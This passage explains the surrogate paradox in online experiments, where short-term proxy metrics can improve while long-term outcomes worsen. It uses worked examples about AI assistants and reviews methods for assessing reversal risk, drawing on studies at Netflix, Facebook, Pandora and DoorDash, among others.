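Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to leave programmers more skilled after a year, and uses the number of bugs they fix in the first two weeks as the surrogate. Among earlier users, each additional bug fixed per week was associated with a score 0.2 points higher on a skills test a year later, because fixing bugs is good practice. The company then tests a feature that finds and repairs bugs automatically. Programmers fix five more bugs a week, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 1 point. But they no longer work out what went wrong themselves, and losing that practice lowers their scores by 3 points, for a net fall of 2 points.

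The loss of practice is a direct effect because it doesn't pass through the number of bugs fixed. The outcome gets worse whenever a harmful direct effect is larger than the benefit that passes through the surrogate.

Here, the version of the feature that most improves the surrogate in the two-week test also does the most harm. If the company automates twice as much of the work and both effects double, programmers fix ten more bugs a week but lose 4 points instead of 2.

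The arrhythmia drugs may similarly have suppressed harmless extra beats while making dangerous rhythms more likely. The trial's data are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it.

### Confounding between the surrogate and the outcome

Confounding made a gain look too large in the earlier example of enthusiastic users. It can also hide a loss if the surrogate is correlated with good outcomes but does not cause them. For example, a company might find that users who send more messages to its assistant are more likely to still subscribe a year later. The hidden cause is that people with plenty of work suited to the assistant send many messages and renew their subscriptions, although typing the messages is a nuisance.

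Suppose that each additional message a user sends per week is associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of renewal in the historical data, but that having to send one more message lowers the chance by 0.2 points. The company tests a version that asks more clarifying questions, and users send three more messages a week. Based on the historical data, the company predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 1.5 points, but it falls by 0.6.

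This error can occur even with random assignment, because the A/B test randomises who gets the new version, not how many messages people send. The link between messages and renewal may still reflect the kind of work people do. To learn how the number of messages affects renewal, the company would need experiments that change that number and measure renewal.

This example fits the looser definition of the paradox but not Chen and colleagues' stricter one, because sending messages harms the outcome. Under the stricter definition, confounding causes a reversal only when combined with something else, such as a harmful direct effect or effects that differ between people. In the heart drug example, the hidden trait affects both arrhythmia and survival, and also determines whom the drug helps. Yin and colleagues show that without such a hidden factor, a drug that worked only through the surrogate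 would have an effect on survival equal to its effect on the surrogate multiplied by the surrogate's effect on survival. If both of those effects were positive, the drug's effect on survival would be positive too.

### A treatment that moves the surrogate in the wrong people

A treatment can also improve the average surrogate and worsen the average outcome when it helps many people a little and harms a few people a lot. In the earlier example of the assistant that stops asking for confirmation, the surrogate, S, is the number of tasks it finishes per week during the test, and the outcome is the number of hours it saves each user per month later in the year.

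Ninety percent of users typically use the assistant for tasks like tidying a folder. The feature raises their S by 1, and each additional task saves 0.1 hours a month. The other 10 percent use the assistant for work such as reconciling accounts, where each task saves 5 hours a month. These users don't trust an assistant that changes their records without asking, so they give it less to do, and their S falls by 2.

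| | Effect on S | Hours saved per unit of S | Effect on hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of users | +1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 10% of users | −2 | 5 | −10 |
| Average | +0.7 | 0.59 | −0.91 |

The feature raises the surrogate by 0.7 on average, and the surrogate helps everyone, by an average of 0.59 hours per task. Multiplying these averages suggests a gain of 0.41 hours a month. The actual effect is a loss of 0.91 hours, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If a is the feature's effect on a user's S and b is what each unit of S is worth to that user, then

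E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), measures whether the feature raises S more among users for whom S is worth more. Here the feature raises S more among users for whom S is worth less, so the covariance is negative, at −1.32, and 0.41 − 1.32 = −0.91.

The company can avoid this error if it knows which users are bookkeepers and which are casual users. An index with separate weights for the two groups would give the right answer, since the feature has no direct effect in this example. Without that information, the company sees only an average gain of 0.7 tasks. It cannot tell which users lost two tasks a week, because each user is in only one arm of the test. At most, it might notice that more users in the treatment arm finish very few tasks.

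### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out a reversal. S(1) and S(0) are a user's surrogate values with and without the treatment, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the corresponding outcomes. Higher values are better for both the surrogate and the outcome.

- In each arm, P(Y > y | S = s) rises with s. Users with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
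- P(S(1) > s) ≥ P(S(0) > s) for every s. The treatment shifts the surrogate up throughout its range, as well as on average.
- P(Y(1) > y | S(1) = s) ≥ P(Y(0) > y | S(0) = s) for every s. Among users with the same surrogate, those in the treatment arm do at least as well as those in the control arm.

To see why these are enough, let μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) be the average outcomes of users with surrogate s in the treatment and control arms. The treatment effect is then the sum of two parts:

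E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = { E[μ₀(S(1))] − E[μ₀(S(0))] } + E[ μ₁(S(1)) − μ₀(S(1)) ]

The part in curly brackets is the effect the treatment would have on the outcome if it changed the surrogate but kept the control arm's relationship between surrogate and outcome. This part cannot be negative if the treatment shifts the surrogate's whole distribution upward and higher surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. The remaining part compares outcomes between the arms at the same surrogate values, and the last condition ensures that it is not negative.

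That last condition requires more than the absence of a harmful direct effect. The hypothetical heart drug has no direct effect but still fails the condition. Among patients with arrhythmia, 97 percent survive without the drug and about 10 percent survive with it, because those who still have arrhythmia on the drug come mostly from group A, for whom arrhythmia is fatal. Confounding violates the condition in the same way. In the subscription example, users who send ten messages a week in the treatment arm tend to have less suitable work than users who send ten in the control arm, and are less likely to renew.

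All three conditions can be checked in a study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, but such a study already shows whether the treatment helped or harmed. The conditions would be useful in a new study that measures only the surrogate. However, only the upward shift can be checked there, because the other two conditions need outcome data. Hsiao and colleagues point out that meeting the conditions in the old study guards against the paradox in the new one only under a strict form of the comparability assumption, which they consider unlikely to hold.

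Comparability is especially doubtful for a new AI feature. The fact that an earlier feature had no harmful effect of its own is little reason to expect the same of one that removes a different kind of work from the user.

A failed check is also hard to interpret because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A treatment can violate one and still improve the outcome. In the heart drug example, if group A were small enough, the drug would save more people than it killed but still fail the last condition.

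Yin and colleagues offer a test that uses less information, for cases where the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no measurements. It needs surrogate data from both arms of the new study and outcome data only for the control treatment, which an earlier study can supply. It also requires the average causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome, γ. In the basic version, the treatment must have no direct effect. The paradox is then impossible if γ exceeds the smaller of these two quantities:

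2 × P(Y = 1, S = 1 | control) + P(Y = 0, S = 0 | control)

P(S = 0 | treatment) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | control)

For the heart drug, these values are about 0.62 and 0.37. The surrogate's effect on survival, γ, is 0.30, which is below both, so the test correctly does not rule out a reversal. To rule one out, γ must be large as well as positive. If γ is too small, the data are compatible with the paradox, and no other analysis of the same data could exclude it. A company would struggle to supply γ because it would need to know the effect of changing only the surrogate.

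### Estimating the risk from many past trials

An analyst who cannot rule out the paradox can try to estimate how likely it is. Elliott and colleagues proposed a method in 2015, which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues set out in detail. It uses the estimated effects on both the surrogate and the outcome from many past trials. The method assumes that the true effects follow a joint normal distribution and that the new trial's effects come from the same distribution. It then calculates the probability that the new treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome.

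Once the effect on the surrogate is known, the method can update this probability. Suppose that in a company's past experiments, the effect on tasks finished per week averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The effect on useful tasks per week in later months averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.7. If a new feature raises finished tasks by s, its expected long-term effect is

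0.05 + 0.7 × (0.1 / 0.3) × (s − 0.2)

and the standard deviation around this prediction is 0.1 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.07. For a feature that raises finished tasks by 0.4, the expected effect is about 0.10, and the probability that the true effect is negative is about 9 percent. To bring that probability down to 5 percent, the feature would have to raise finished tasks by about 0.49. These figures ignore sampling error in the new test, which would raise the required gain.

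Reversals can be common even when the correlation is high if most treatments have effects close to zero, because a small error in the prediction is then enough to change the sign. This matters for A/B tests because many product changes have small effects. If nearly all treatments have large benefits, reversals may be rare even with a weak correlation.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend the method to include participants' characteristics. The risk of a reversal may differ between groups, such as older and younger patients, and a new trial may enrol a different mix from earlier ones. The extension can estimate the risk for each group, but it is hard to fit with more than a few characteristics if their effects vary between trials.

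The most doubtful assumption for a new kind of feature is that it resembles the old ones. In the coding example, more automation increased both the gain in the surrogate and the loss of skill. If the company's past experiments were mostly changes to menus and response speed, a company using this method would take that large gain as a sign of safety.

### Estimating the risk from one earlier study

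Hsiao and colleagues developed a method for analysts who have only one earlier study with outcome data. The analyst first uses that study to estimate two curves, one for the treatment arm and one for the control arm, that show the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. These curves may not hold in the new study, so the analyst generates several hundred altered versions of them and applies each pair to the new study's surrogate values. Each pair gives a different estimate of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

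The resilience probability is the share of these implied effects that are negative, so despite its name, a high value means a high risk of reversal. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the implied effects, the tenth in the paper's application, so a positive bound means that at least 90 percent of the altered curves imply a benefit. The resilience set contains all the assumptions about the size and shape of the alterations for which the bound is not negative. An analyst can use it to see how far the curves would have to move before a reversal became a real possibility.

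The results depend heavily on how much alteration the analyst allows. In the versions Hsiao and colleagues use, the implied effects follow a normal distribution centred on what the old curves predict. Suppose the curves from an earlier experiment predict that the feature will add 0.08 useful tasks per week. If the alterations give the implied effects a standard deviation of 0.05, the resilience probability is about 5 percent and the bound is +0.02. For the same feature and test, a standard deviation of 0.15 gives a probability of 30 percent and a bound of −0.11.

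Centring the alterations on the old curves is also a strong assumption, because it makes helpful and harmful departures equally likely. If the old curves predict a gain, the resilience probability stays below 50 percent however large the alterations are. An analyst who expects harm for a specific reason, such as the feature removing practice, would have to shift the curves as well as let them vary.

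Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two HIV trials that each compared taking three drugs with taking two. The surrogate was the change over 24 weeks in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial, with 830 patients in the analysis, measured both. The later one, with 352 patients, measured only CD4 cells. The researchers altered the curves with polynomials, with Gaussian processes, which produce smooth random curves, and with Fourier series, which add waves together.

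| How the curves can change | Resilience probability (standard error) | Resilience bound (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.014 (0.014) | +0.408 (0.114) |
| Polynomial | 0.036 (0.014) | +0.308 (0.106) |
| Fourier series | 0.144 (0.027) | −0.184 (0.114) |

An analyst would report a low risk using Gaussian processes but a possible reversal using Fourier series. Hsiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the rapid fluctuations that Fourier series allow. But they also gave the Fourier alterations variances five to ten times as large as the polynomial ones, which may explain part of the difference. The later trial has no data on the outcome, so nobody can check which answer was closest. The standard errors don't help either, because they are calculated with the chosen alterations held fixed.

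The method is most useful for showing what a favourable conclusion depends on. To reach one, a company would need at least one earlier experiment on a similar feature that followed both arms until the outcome was known. It would also have to argue, from what it knows about the product, that the link between surrogate and outcome is unlikely to have changed by more than a stated amount.

### Extensions from 2026

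When several earlier studies are available, *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the size of the alterations from how much the curves differed between those studies. The analyst no longer has to choose the size, but still chooses the type of curve. In one of the paper's simulations, the true probability of a reversal was 8 percent. The method's average estimate was also 8 percent with flexible curves, but 84 percent with straight lines. Elliott's method gave 38 percent, but the simulation did not satisfy that method's assumptions.

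They also tried the method on data from schizophrenia trials that compared risperidone and haloperidol. They treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and used a short symptom questionnaire as a surrogate for a longer one. They held out two psychiatrists. The estimated probability of a reversal was 0.15 for the one whose patients showed a reversal and 0.02 for the one whose patients improved on both questionnaires.

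Hsiao and Parast take this as support for the method, because the riskier case received the higher estimate. The evidence is weak because the standard errors, 0.345 and 0.308, were far larger than the difference between the estimates. Some psychiatrists in the analysis had as few as six patients in each arm, and a reversal observed in groups that small may be due to chance.

Each person in a trial is in only one arm, so the trial can't show directly whether the people whose surrogate improves are also those whose outcome improves. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of possible relationships that fit the data and calculate how well the surrogate can explain individual effects in the worst case. The result runs from 0, which means the surrogate might explain none of these effects,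 towards 1.

One study tested whether the change in kidney function after 18 months could stand in for the change after two years in a trial of a very-low-protein diet. The estimate depended on which earlier trial was used. It was 0.596 with a trial of the drug dapagliflozin, 0.282 with another diet trial, and 0.000 with a trial of the drug aliskiren, which was the largest of the three with 8,150 patients. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors between 0.18 and 0.27. A value of zero means the data can't guarantee that the surrogate is useful, but it doesn't prove that the surrogate is bad.

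This method needs one earlier trial that measured both the proxy and the outcome, and the characteristics of the people in the new population. The analyst decides which relationships between the two unobservable halves of the data are plausible, and allowing a wider range of relationships gives a more cautious answer. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike in both settings. That is a strong assumption in the kidney example, where two of the earlier trials tested drugs and the new one tested a diet.

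A positive result guarantees that effects on the surrogate and the outcome tend to go in the same direction for individuals, but the average effects can still go in opposite directions. In the example of the assistant that stops asking, 90 percent of users finish more tasks and save more time, and 10 percent finish fewer and save less. The two effects go in the same direction for every user, yet the average number of finished tasks rises while the average time saved falls. Liu and colleagues give separate conditions for ruling out such a reversal.

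## How well short-term effects have predicted long-term ones on online platforms

Some online experiments run long enough to show both the early and the late effects of a change, so companies can count how often early effects fail to predict late ones. For ordinary product changes followed over about two months, the predictions have mostly held. The clearest reversals on record involve changes to the quality of what users saw, and some took much longer than two months to appear.

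### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 1,098 test arms from 200 Netflix experiments on the algorithms that personalise what members see. The outcome was a daily metric for each member, averaged over the first 63 days. They asked whether a surrogate index built from the first 14 days would have led to the same decisions.

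The index was an autosurrogate with a separate weight for each day:

predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is a member's value of the metric on day 1, Y₂ the value on day 2, and so on. The researchers learned the weights either from the same members' behaviour in the 63 days before the test or from another test in the same area of the product. With either set of weights, the average difference between the index's estimate and the effect measured at day 63 was close to zero, although large errors were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

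If Netflix launched every arm with a significantly positive effect, the 14-day index and the 63-day measurement would lead to the same decision about 95 percent of the time. Of the arms that were significantly positive on the index, 79 percent were also significantly positive at day 63 (precision). The index also detected 65 percent of all the arms that were significantly positive at day 63 (recall).

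The 95 percent figure is high partly because most arms had no significant effect. The three rates together imply that only about 10 percent of arms qualified for launch at day 63, so a company that never launched anything would have made the "right" decision about 90 percent of the time. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

| Approximate number of arms | Index says launch | Index says don't launch |
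|---|---|---|
| Significantly positive at day 63 | 68 | 37 |
| Not significantly positive at day 63 | 18 | 975 |

For delayed harm, the most important result is that none of the 18 or so mistaken launches was significantly negative at day 63. About 21 percent of all arms had a significant effect by then, either positive or negative. If 10 percent were significantly positive, roughly 125 arms were significantly negative, and the index would have kept Netflix from launching any of them. Zero errors in 125 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4 percent, or somewhat more if arms in the same test behave alike.

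Zhang and colleagues argue that the time saved is probably worth the missed launches. With 65 percent recall, Netflix would need about 53 percent more tests to find as many good changes, but cutting tests from two months to two weeks would let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests require few resources and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

The comparison favoured the index in two ways. The first 14 days make up two-ninths of the 63-day average, so the index was partly predicting what had already been measured. Both estimates also came from the same members. If one arm happened to include more enthusiastic viewers, its early and late results would both be higher, which would make the two estimates agree.

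The study also covered a narrow range of cases. All the tests changed personalisation algorithms, a mature part of the product with many precedents. The outcome was the long-term version of the metric used to predict it, and "long-term" meant nine weeks. These results give a company some reason to predict two months of use from two weeks of use, but none to predict lost skills or lost files that way, or to trust the forecast for a new kind of product.

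### What practitioners have seen

Consistent with the Netflix results, most experts at the 2026 industry workshop did not regard reversals as a common problem, according to Sigerson and colleagues. They thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are because reversals are more interesting than agreement. As evidence, Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other. This definition of a reversal is demanding, since it excludes a significant gain that turned into a loss too small to distinguish from zero.

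Short-term and long-term effects differ in size much more often than in sign. When Pinterest tested badges, the effect on daily users shrank from 7 percent to 2.5 percent but stayed positive. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users, so a one-week test would record only a small part of it.

Participants also found it hard to improve on an autosurrogate. They mostly judged surrogates by whether early and late results agreed in sign and significance, which is easier to achieve than predicting the size of an effect. They expected autosurrogates to do poorly when the outcome is an infrequent event such as a travel booking, when a change trades engagement against revenue, or when the product is new or radically changed. Some outcomes have no short-term version. For example, a two-week test can't measure the share of people who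 use a product at least once a month.

Many participants preferred a simple index even where a complicated one might predict better. Managers want to know why an index moved, and they lose trust in it if nobody can tell them.

There was broad agreement that a company should learn an index's weights from past experiments when it can, because confounding distorts weights learned from historical data. But estimating them from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has proxies, and few platforms have enough. Two organisations that built indices from historical data reported that launch decisions based on them generally matched those based on the long-term outcome. However, such checks often have too little data to detect a failed assumption.

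Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, so the claim that reversals are rare rests largely on experience. Long-running experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams tend to stop ordinary tests early if the effects are very large, whether good or bad, and keep long-term control groups only for their most important changes. Because teams stop obviously bad changes soonest, they have more evidence on whether predicted benefits last than on whether predicted harms do.

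This selection can hide reversals of both kinds. If a change looks bad after two weeks, the team usually drops it and never learns whether it would have turned out well. If a change looks good, the team usually gives it to everyone, so no control group remains for detecting a later harm unless the company has kept a holdback.

### Reversals that platforms have documented

Workshop participants said that reversals are more likely in some pricing tests, in games that push players hard to spend money, and when a platform changes how it handles the quality or relevance of content. Most of the public examples involve content quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the report of an earlier workshop, describes two of them in more detail.

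| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook ranked posts for a random group without some of its quality signals | Impressions (items shown) were about 0.4% higher after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube gave "trashy" or tabloid-style videos a lower rank | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the control group after three months |
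| Bing deliberately returned less relevant results | Users put more effort into refining queries | Users came back less often |

In the Facebook ranking experiment, most of the effect came from switching off two signals, one that lowered the rank of clickbait and one that did the same for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. The early effects on impressions and YouTube watch time were half a percent or less, but platforms with millions of users routinely make decisions based on effects of that size.

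Clickbait probably has a harmful direct effect on long-term use. A misleading headline gets a click today, but each disappointment makes the reader a little less likely to return. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that lower-quality items attract more engagement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an internal Facebook analysis of posts with very high reach, which found that users were more likely than average to rate these posts "bad for the world". A ranking system optimized for engagement will therefore tend to show more of this material, and a short test will record the clicks before most of the disappointment sets in. YouTube's experiment showed the same process in reverse, as the platform gave up some immediate viewing and gained more later.

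Bing's experiment looks more like a case of confounding. In ordinary data, people who search often may be those who find the search engine useful, so a high number of queries looks like a good sign. A surrogate based on the number of queries would therefore have counted the extra queries caused by bad results as a benefit.

The notification experiment suggests that the effect builds up with repeated exposure. A notification can bring someone back within minutes, but people who receive many irrelevant ones may gradually learn to ignore them all. None of these explanations is certain, because the experiments show that the effects reversed but not why. The results in the table are also averages, so they can't rule out the remaining possible cause of reversal, that a change moves the surrogate in the wrong people.

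Two of the four changes, YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's notification filter, were beneficial but looked harmful at first. A company that relied on two-week tests would have cancelled both. The other two cases are more worrying when the concern is delayed harm, because the worse product would have looked better in the early numbers.

The Netflix study is also less reassuring because it measured effects only up to day 63. The effect in Facebook's ranking experiment reversed at some point between one month and two years, and the effect in its notification experiment did so at some point during the first year. If both experiments had been checked only up to day 63, their early and late effects could have appeared to agree.

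### Checking a surrogate across many experiments

Trial-level validation is a more systematic way to judge a surrogate. It tests whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more, not whether individuals with better surrogate values have better outcomes.

In breast cancer trials, a short-term outcome has helped identify which patients were likely to do well but given almost no indication of which treatment was better. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and if the surgeon then finds no remaining tumour, they have had a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had a 56 percent lower rate of relapse, death and similar events than other patients, but treatments that produced more complete responses did not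 reliably reduce those events.

To check a surrogate at the trial level, an analyst collects experiments that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Each experiment supplies one point, and the analyst fits a line through them:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line explains. It ranges from 0, when the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, when every point lies on the line. In the breast cancer analysis, R² was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. A different surrogate was a much better predictor in patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type that responds to targeted drugs. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, the effect on survival without a relapse predicted the effect on overall survival with an R²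 of 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00).

Even when R² is high, the company still has to decide how large an improvement in the surrogate is enough. Medical statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95 percent prediction interval for the outcome lies entirely above zero. The table applies this to the earlier example of a company's past experiments, in which effects on finished tasks averaged 0.2 per week and the correlation was 0.7 (an R² of 0.49).

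| R² across past experiments | Smallest rise in finished tasks that predicts a benefit | Share of experiments expected to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 45% |
| 0.49 | 0.59 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 1.49 | about 1 in 100,000 |

With an R² of 0.90, the company could use the surrogate to approve a typical good feature, but with an R² of 0.10 it would almost never see an improvement large enough to justify a launch. The thresholds would be even higher if the calculation included uncertainty about the fitted line and sampling error in the new test.

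The relationship between a surrogate and the long-term outcome can also change after the surrogate has been validated. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progresses was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of effective treatments given after progression may have weakened the link. They also warn that a surrogate's good record with older drugs may not carry over to a drug that works in a new way. Sigerson and colleagues report the same concern on platforms, where a surrogate that works for changes to notifications can be very misleading for changes to ranking.

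### How shared noise creates a false relationship

Online platforms have many more experiments than medical researchers do, but most of the effects are tiny. Tiny effects are a problem for trial-level validation because the analyst sees only estimated effects, and the errors in the short-term and long-term estimates are correlated.

In the assistant example, busy people finish many tasks in the first two weeks and many useful tasks months later. If chance places a few more busy people in the treatment arm, the feature will appear to raise both counts, and if it places more in the control arm, the feature will appear to lower both. Across many experiments, these imbalances produce an upward-sloping line between the estimated short-term and long-term effects, even if the features do nothing.

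Let s and y be a feature's true effects on the surrogate and the outcome, and let u and v be the sampling errors in the two estimates. The slope of the fitted line is then approximately

[Cov(s, y) + Cov(u, v)] / [Var(s) + Var(u)]

The analyst wants Cov(s, y) / Var(s). The term Cov(u, v) comes only from how users differ from one another.

This term can be large enough to conceal a surrogate paradox. Suppose each extra task a feature gets people to finish early leads to 0.2 fewer useful tasks later, perhaps because people lose practice. Among users in general, however, each extra early task is associated with 0.5 more useful tasks later. If sampling error in the surrogate varies as much as the true effects do, the fitted slope is (−0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = +0.15. The company would conclude that raising the surrogate helps, when it does harm.

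Larger experiments help correct this mistake. With ten times as many users in each, the sampling variance falls to a tenth and the slope becomes about −0.14. More experiments of the same size would only estimate the wrong slope of +0.15 more precisely.

An analyst can expose the problem with placebo experiments, made by shuffling the users' arm labels within each real experiment and calculating the "effects" again. The true effects are now zero, but the shared noise remains. In this example, the placebo results would fall along a line with a slope of 0.5. If the real experiments look much like the placebos, their apparent relationship may be only noise.

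Splitting each experiment removes the shared noise. The analyst randomly divides the users into two halves, each with its own treatment and control group, then estimates the effect on the surrogate in one half and on the outcome in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but a chance surplus of busy people in one half doesn't affect the estimate from the other, so Cov(u, v) drops out.

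| Method | Slope in the example |
|---|---|
| True relationship | −0.20 |
| All users in real experiments | +0.15 |
| Placebo experiments | +0.50 |
| Split experiments | −0.07 |
| Split experiments, corrected for noise in the surrogate | −0.20 |

The simple split gives a slope with the correct sign but too close to zero, because noise in the surrogate still inflates the denominator, and halving the number of users doubles the sampling variance. To correct this, the analyst can replace the variance of the surrogate effects with their covariance between the two halves, which contains only true variation. If the true effects are very small, this covariance will be close to zero and the corrected slope will be unstable.

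Netflix has used the same idea to choose between rules for launching features. If a company always picks the arm with the best result, some winners will have been lucky, so the historical results will exaggerate what the rule achieved. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* by using some of the users to choose the winning arm and the rest to measure its benefit. Using 123 past tests, they estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain in Netflix's main business metric by 33 percent, and Netflix adopted it. The result shows that a better rule can be valuable on average, but not how often the rule would launch something harmful.

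Sometimes a test records the outcome, but too noisily to settle the decision. For example, a subscription service knows who has cancelled by the end of a test, but most changes affect cancellations only slightly. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a weighted average of the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the outcome. The weight on the outcome should increase with the size of the experiment, approaching 100%. At any given size, the surrogate should get more weight if true effects on it have closely tracked true effects on the outcome in past experiments.

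DoorDash, the food-delivery company, has run enough long experiments to forecast the effects of new features from those of past ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 196 of these experiments to predict a feature's effect on day 55 from its daily effects on days 6 to 19. For each new experiment, the method finds earlier ones whose effects followed a similar path, then fits a regression to those. It does not need the surrogacy assumption.

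Hartog and colleagues trained their method on between 50 and 140 experiments at a time and tested it on the next 50. It predicted better than simplified versions of the surrogate index that use only group averages. One reason is that users' behaviour at DoorDash fluctuated much more from day to day than the differences between arms did. But they did not compare their method with a full surrogate index fitted to individual users. They also judged the predictions against effects measured in the same people, so part of the accuracy may come from predicting persistent noise.

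### Weights learned from historical data

Most companies do not have 196 long experiments, so they must learn from historical data. An experiment at the music service Pandora shows how wrong causal estimates from such data can be. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, randomly assigned nearly 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads for 21 months. The group assigned the most ads heard 84 percent more per hour than the group assigned the fewest.

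The researchers then tried to recover the same answers from the 18 million people in the control group, as if there had been no experiment. Some of these people had heard more ads than others for ordinary reasons, such as advertisers' interest in their age group or city.

| Estimated effect of one more ad per hour | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
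| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Comparison based on advertiser demand by age and city | −11.5% | −8.9% |

All three historical estimates of advertising's effect on hours listened were too large, and the more sophisticated methods were less accurate than the simple one. For paid subscriptions, the historical data gave the wrong sign. One more ad per hour raised the share of listeners with an ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points in the experiment, but more advertising was associated with fewer subscriptions in the historical data. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier behaviour made this error larger.

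The effect on hours was probably exaggerated because Pandora limits how often a person hears the same ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears fewer per hour. Heavy listening therefore reduces the number of ads per hour, but in the data light advertising appears to cause heavy listening. Goli and colleagues also followed the same people over time, which removes fixed differences between them, and still overestimated the effect on hours by a factor of about three.

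In these studies, the researchers estimated the effect of advertising itself rather than the link between early and late behaviour, so they did not test a surrogate index. But an index built from historical data depends on a similar comparison between people who differ in ways the data do not record. The Pandora results show that plausible control variables may not remove the resulting bias and can make it worse.

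An effect can also develop slowly without reversing. In this experiment, listening fell further behind for 12 to 15 months before it stabilised, and a test of a month or two could have underestimated the eventual effect by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening again took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. How long a test needs to run therefore depends on the outcome being measured, even for the same change to the same product.

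Development economists can test the index more directly, because they sometimes follow people for years after a programme. One study compared surrogate estimates with the measured long-term results of nine randomised trials. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and it fell short with every fitting method the researchers tried. They suspect that the surrogates missed some of the ways the programmes worked, and that the prediction models added some bias.

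The index's standard errors were only about half as large as those of the actual long-term estimates, so the index again looked more precise than its record justified. There was suggestive evidence that the bias was smaller for simple programmes. The bias did not depend on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the historical data, so a company can't assume that a model that forecasts individual users well will also forecast the effects of the company's features well.

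An index that tends to underestimate benefits may be acceptable for judging whether a programme did enough good to justify its cost. But if it underestimates them because surrogates are missing, it would also tend to underestimate harms.

### When teams aim at the surrogate

Even a surrogate that passed every check can stop predicting long-term effects once people are rewarded for improving it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful when it becomes a target. One participant in the 2026 workshop gave the example of a company whose past experiments show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team then sends every user a notification on day 7, which raises activity that day but gives users no new reason to be active on day 60.

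Early effects predicted long-term ones in the past experiments because most of them raised early activity by improving the product, and the improvements lasted. The notification raises early activity in a different way, so the same relationship no longer applies. The team has broken the surrogate index's comparability assumption by responding to the index.

A shift in the mix of features can make a surrogate less predictive without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose that a real improvement adds 0.5 useful tasks later for each extra task it produces now, while a prompt that nags people to use the assistant removes 0.2. If improvements account for 90 percent of the gains in the surrogate, each extra task now adds an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.43 useful tasks later. Prompts are quicker to build, so teams with a target to meet may build more of them. Once prompts account for 70 percent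 of the gains, each extra task adds only 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.01. The surrogate would continue to rise, but its gains would predict almost no increase in useful tasks later.

People outside the company can exploit a surrogate too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that many of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences had foreign administrators, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Facebook's ranking system rewarded engagement, and the administrators mainly reposted material copied from others that had already attracted a lot of it.

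Old experiments can't reveal this kind of failure because they ran before teams started optimizing for the surrogate. To detect it, a company has to keep measuring the long-term outcome in new experiments, including some on features built to improve the surrogate.

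## Reversals found in AI assistants and tools

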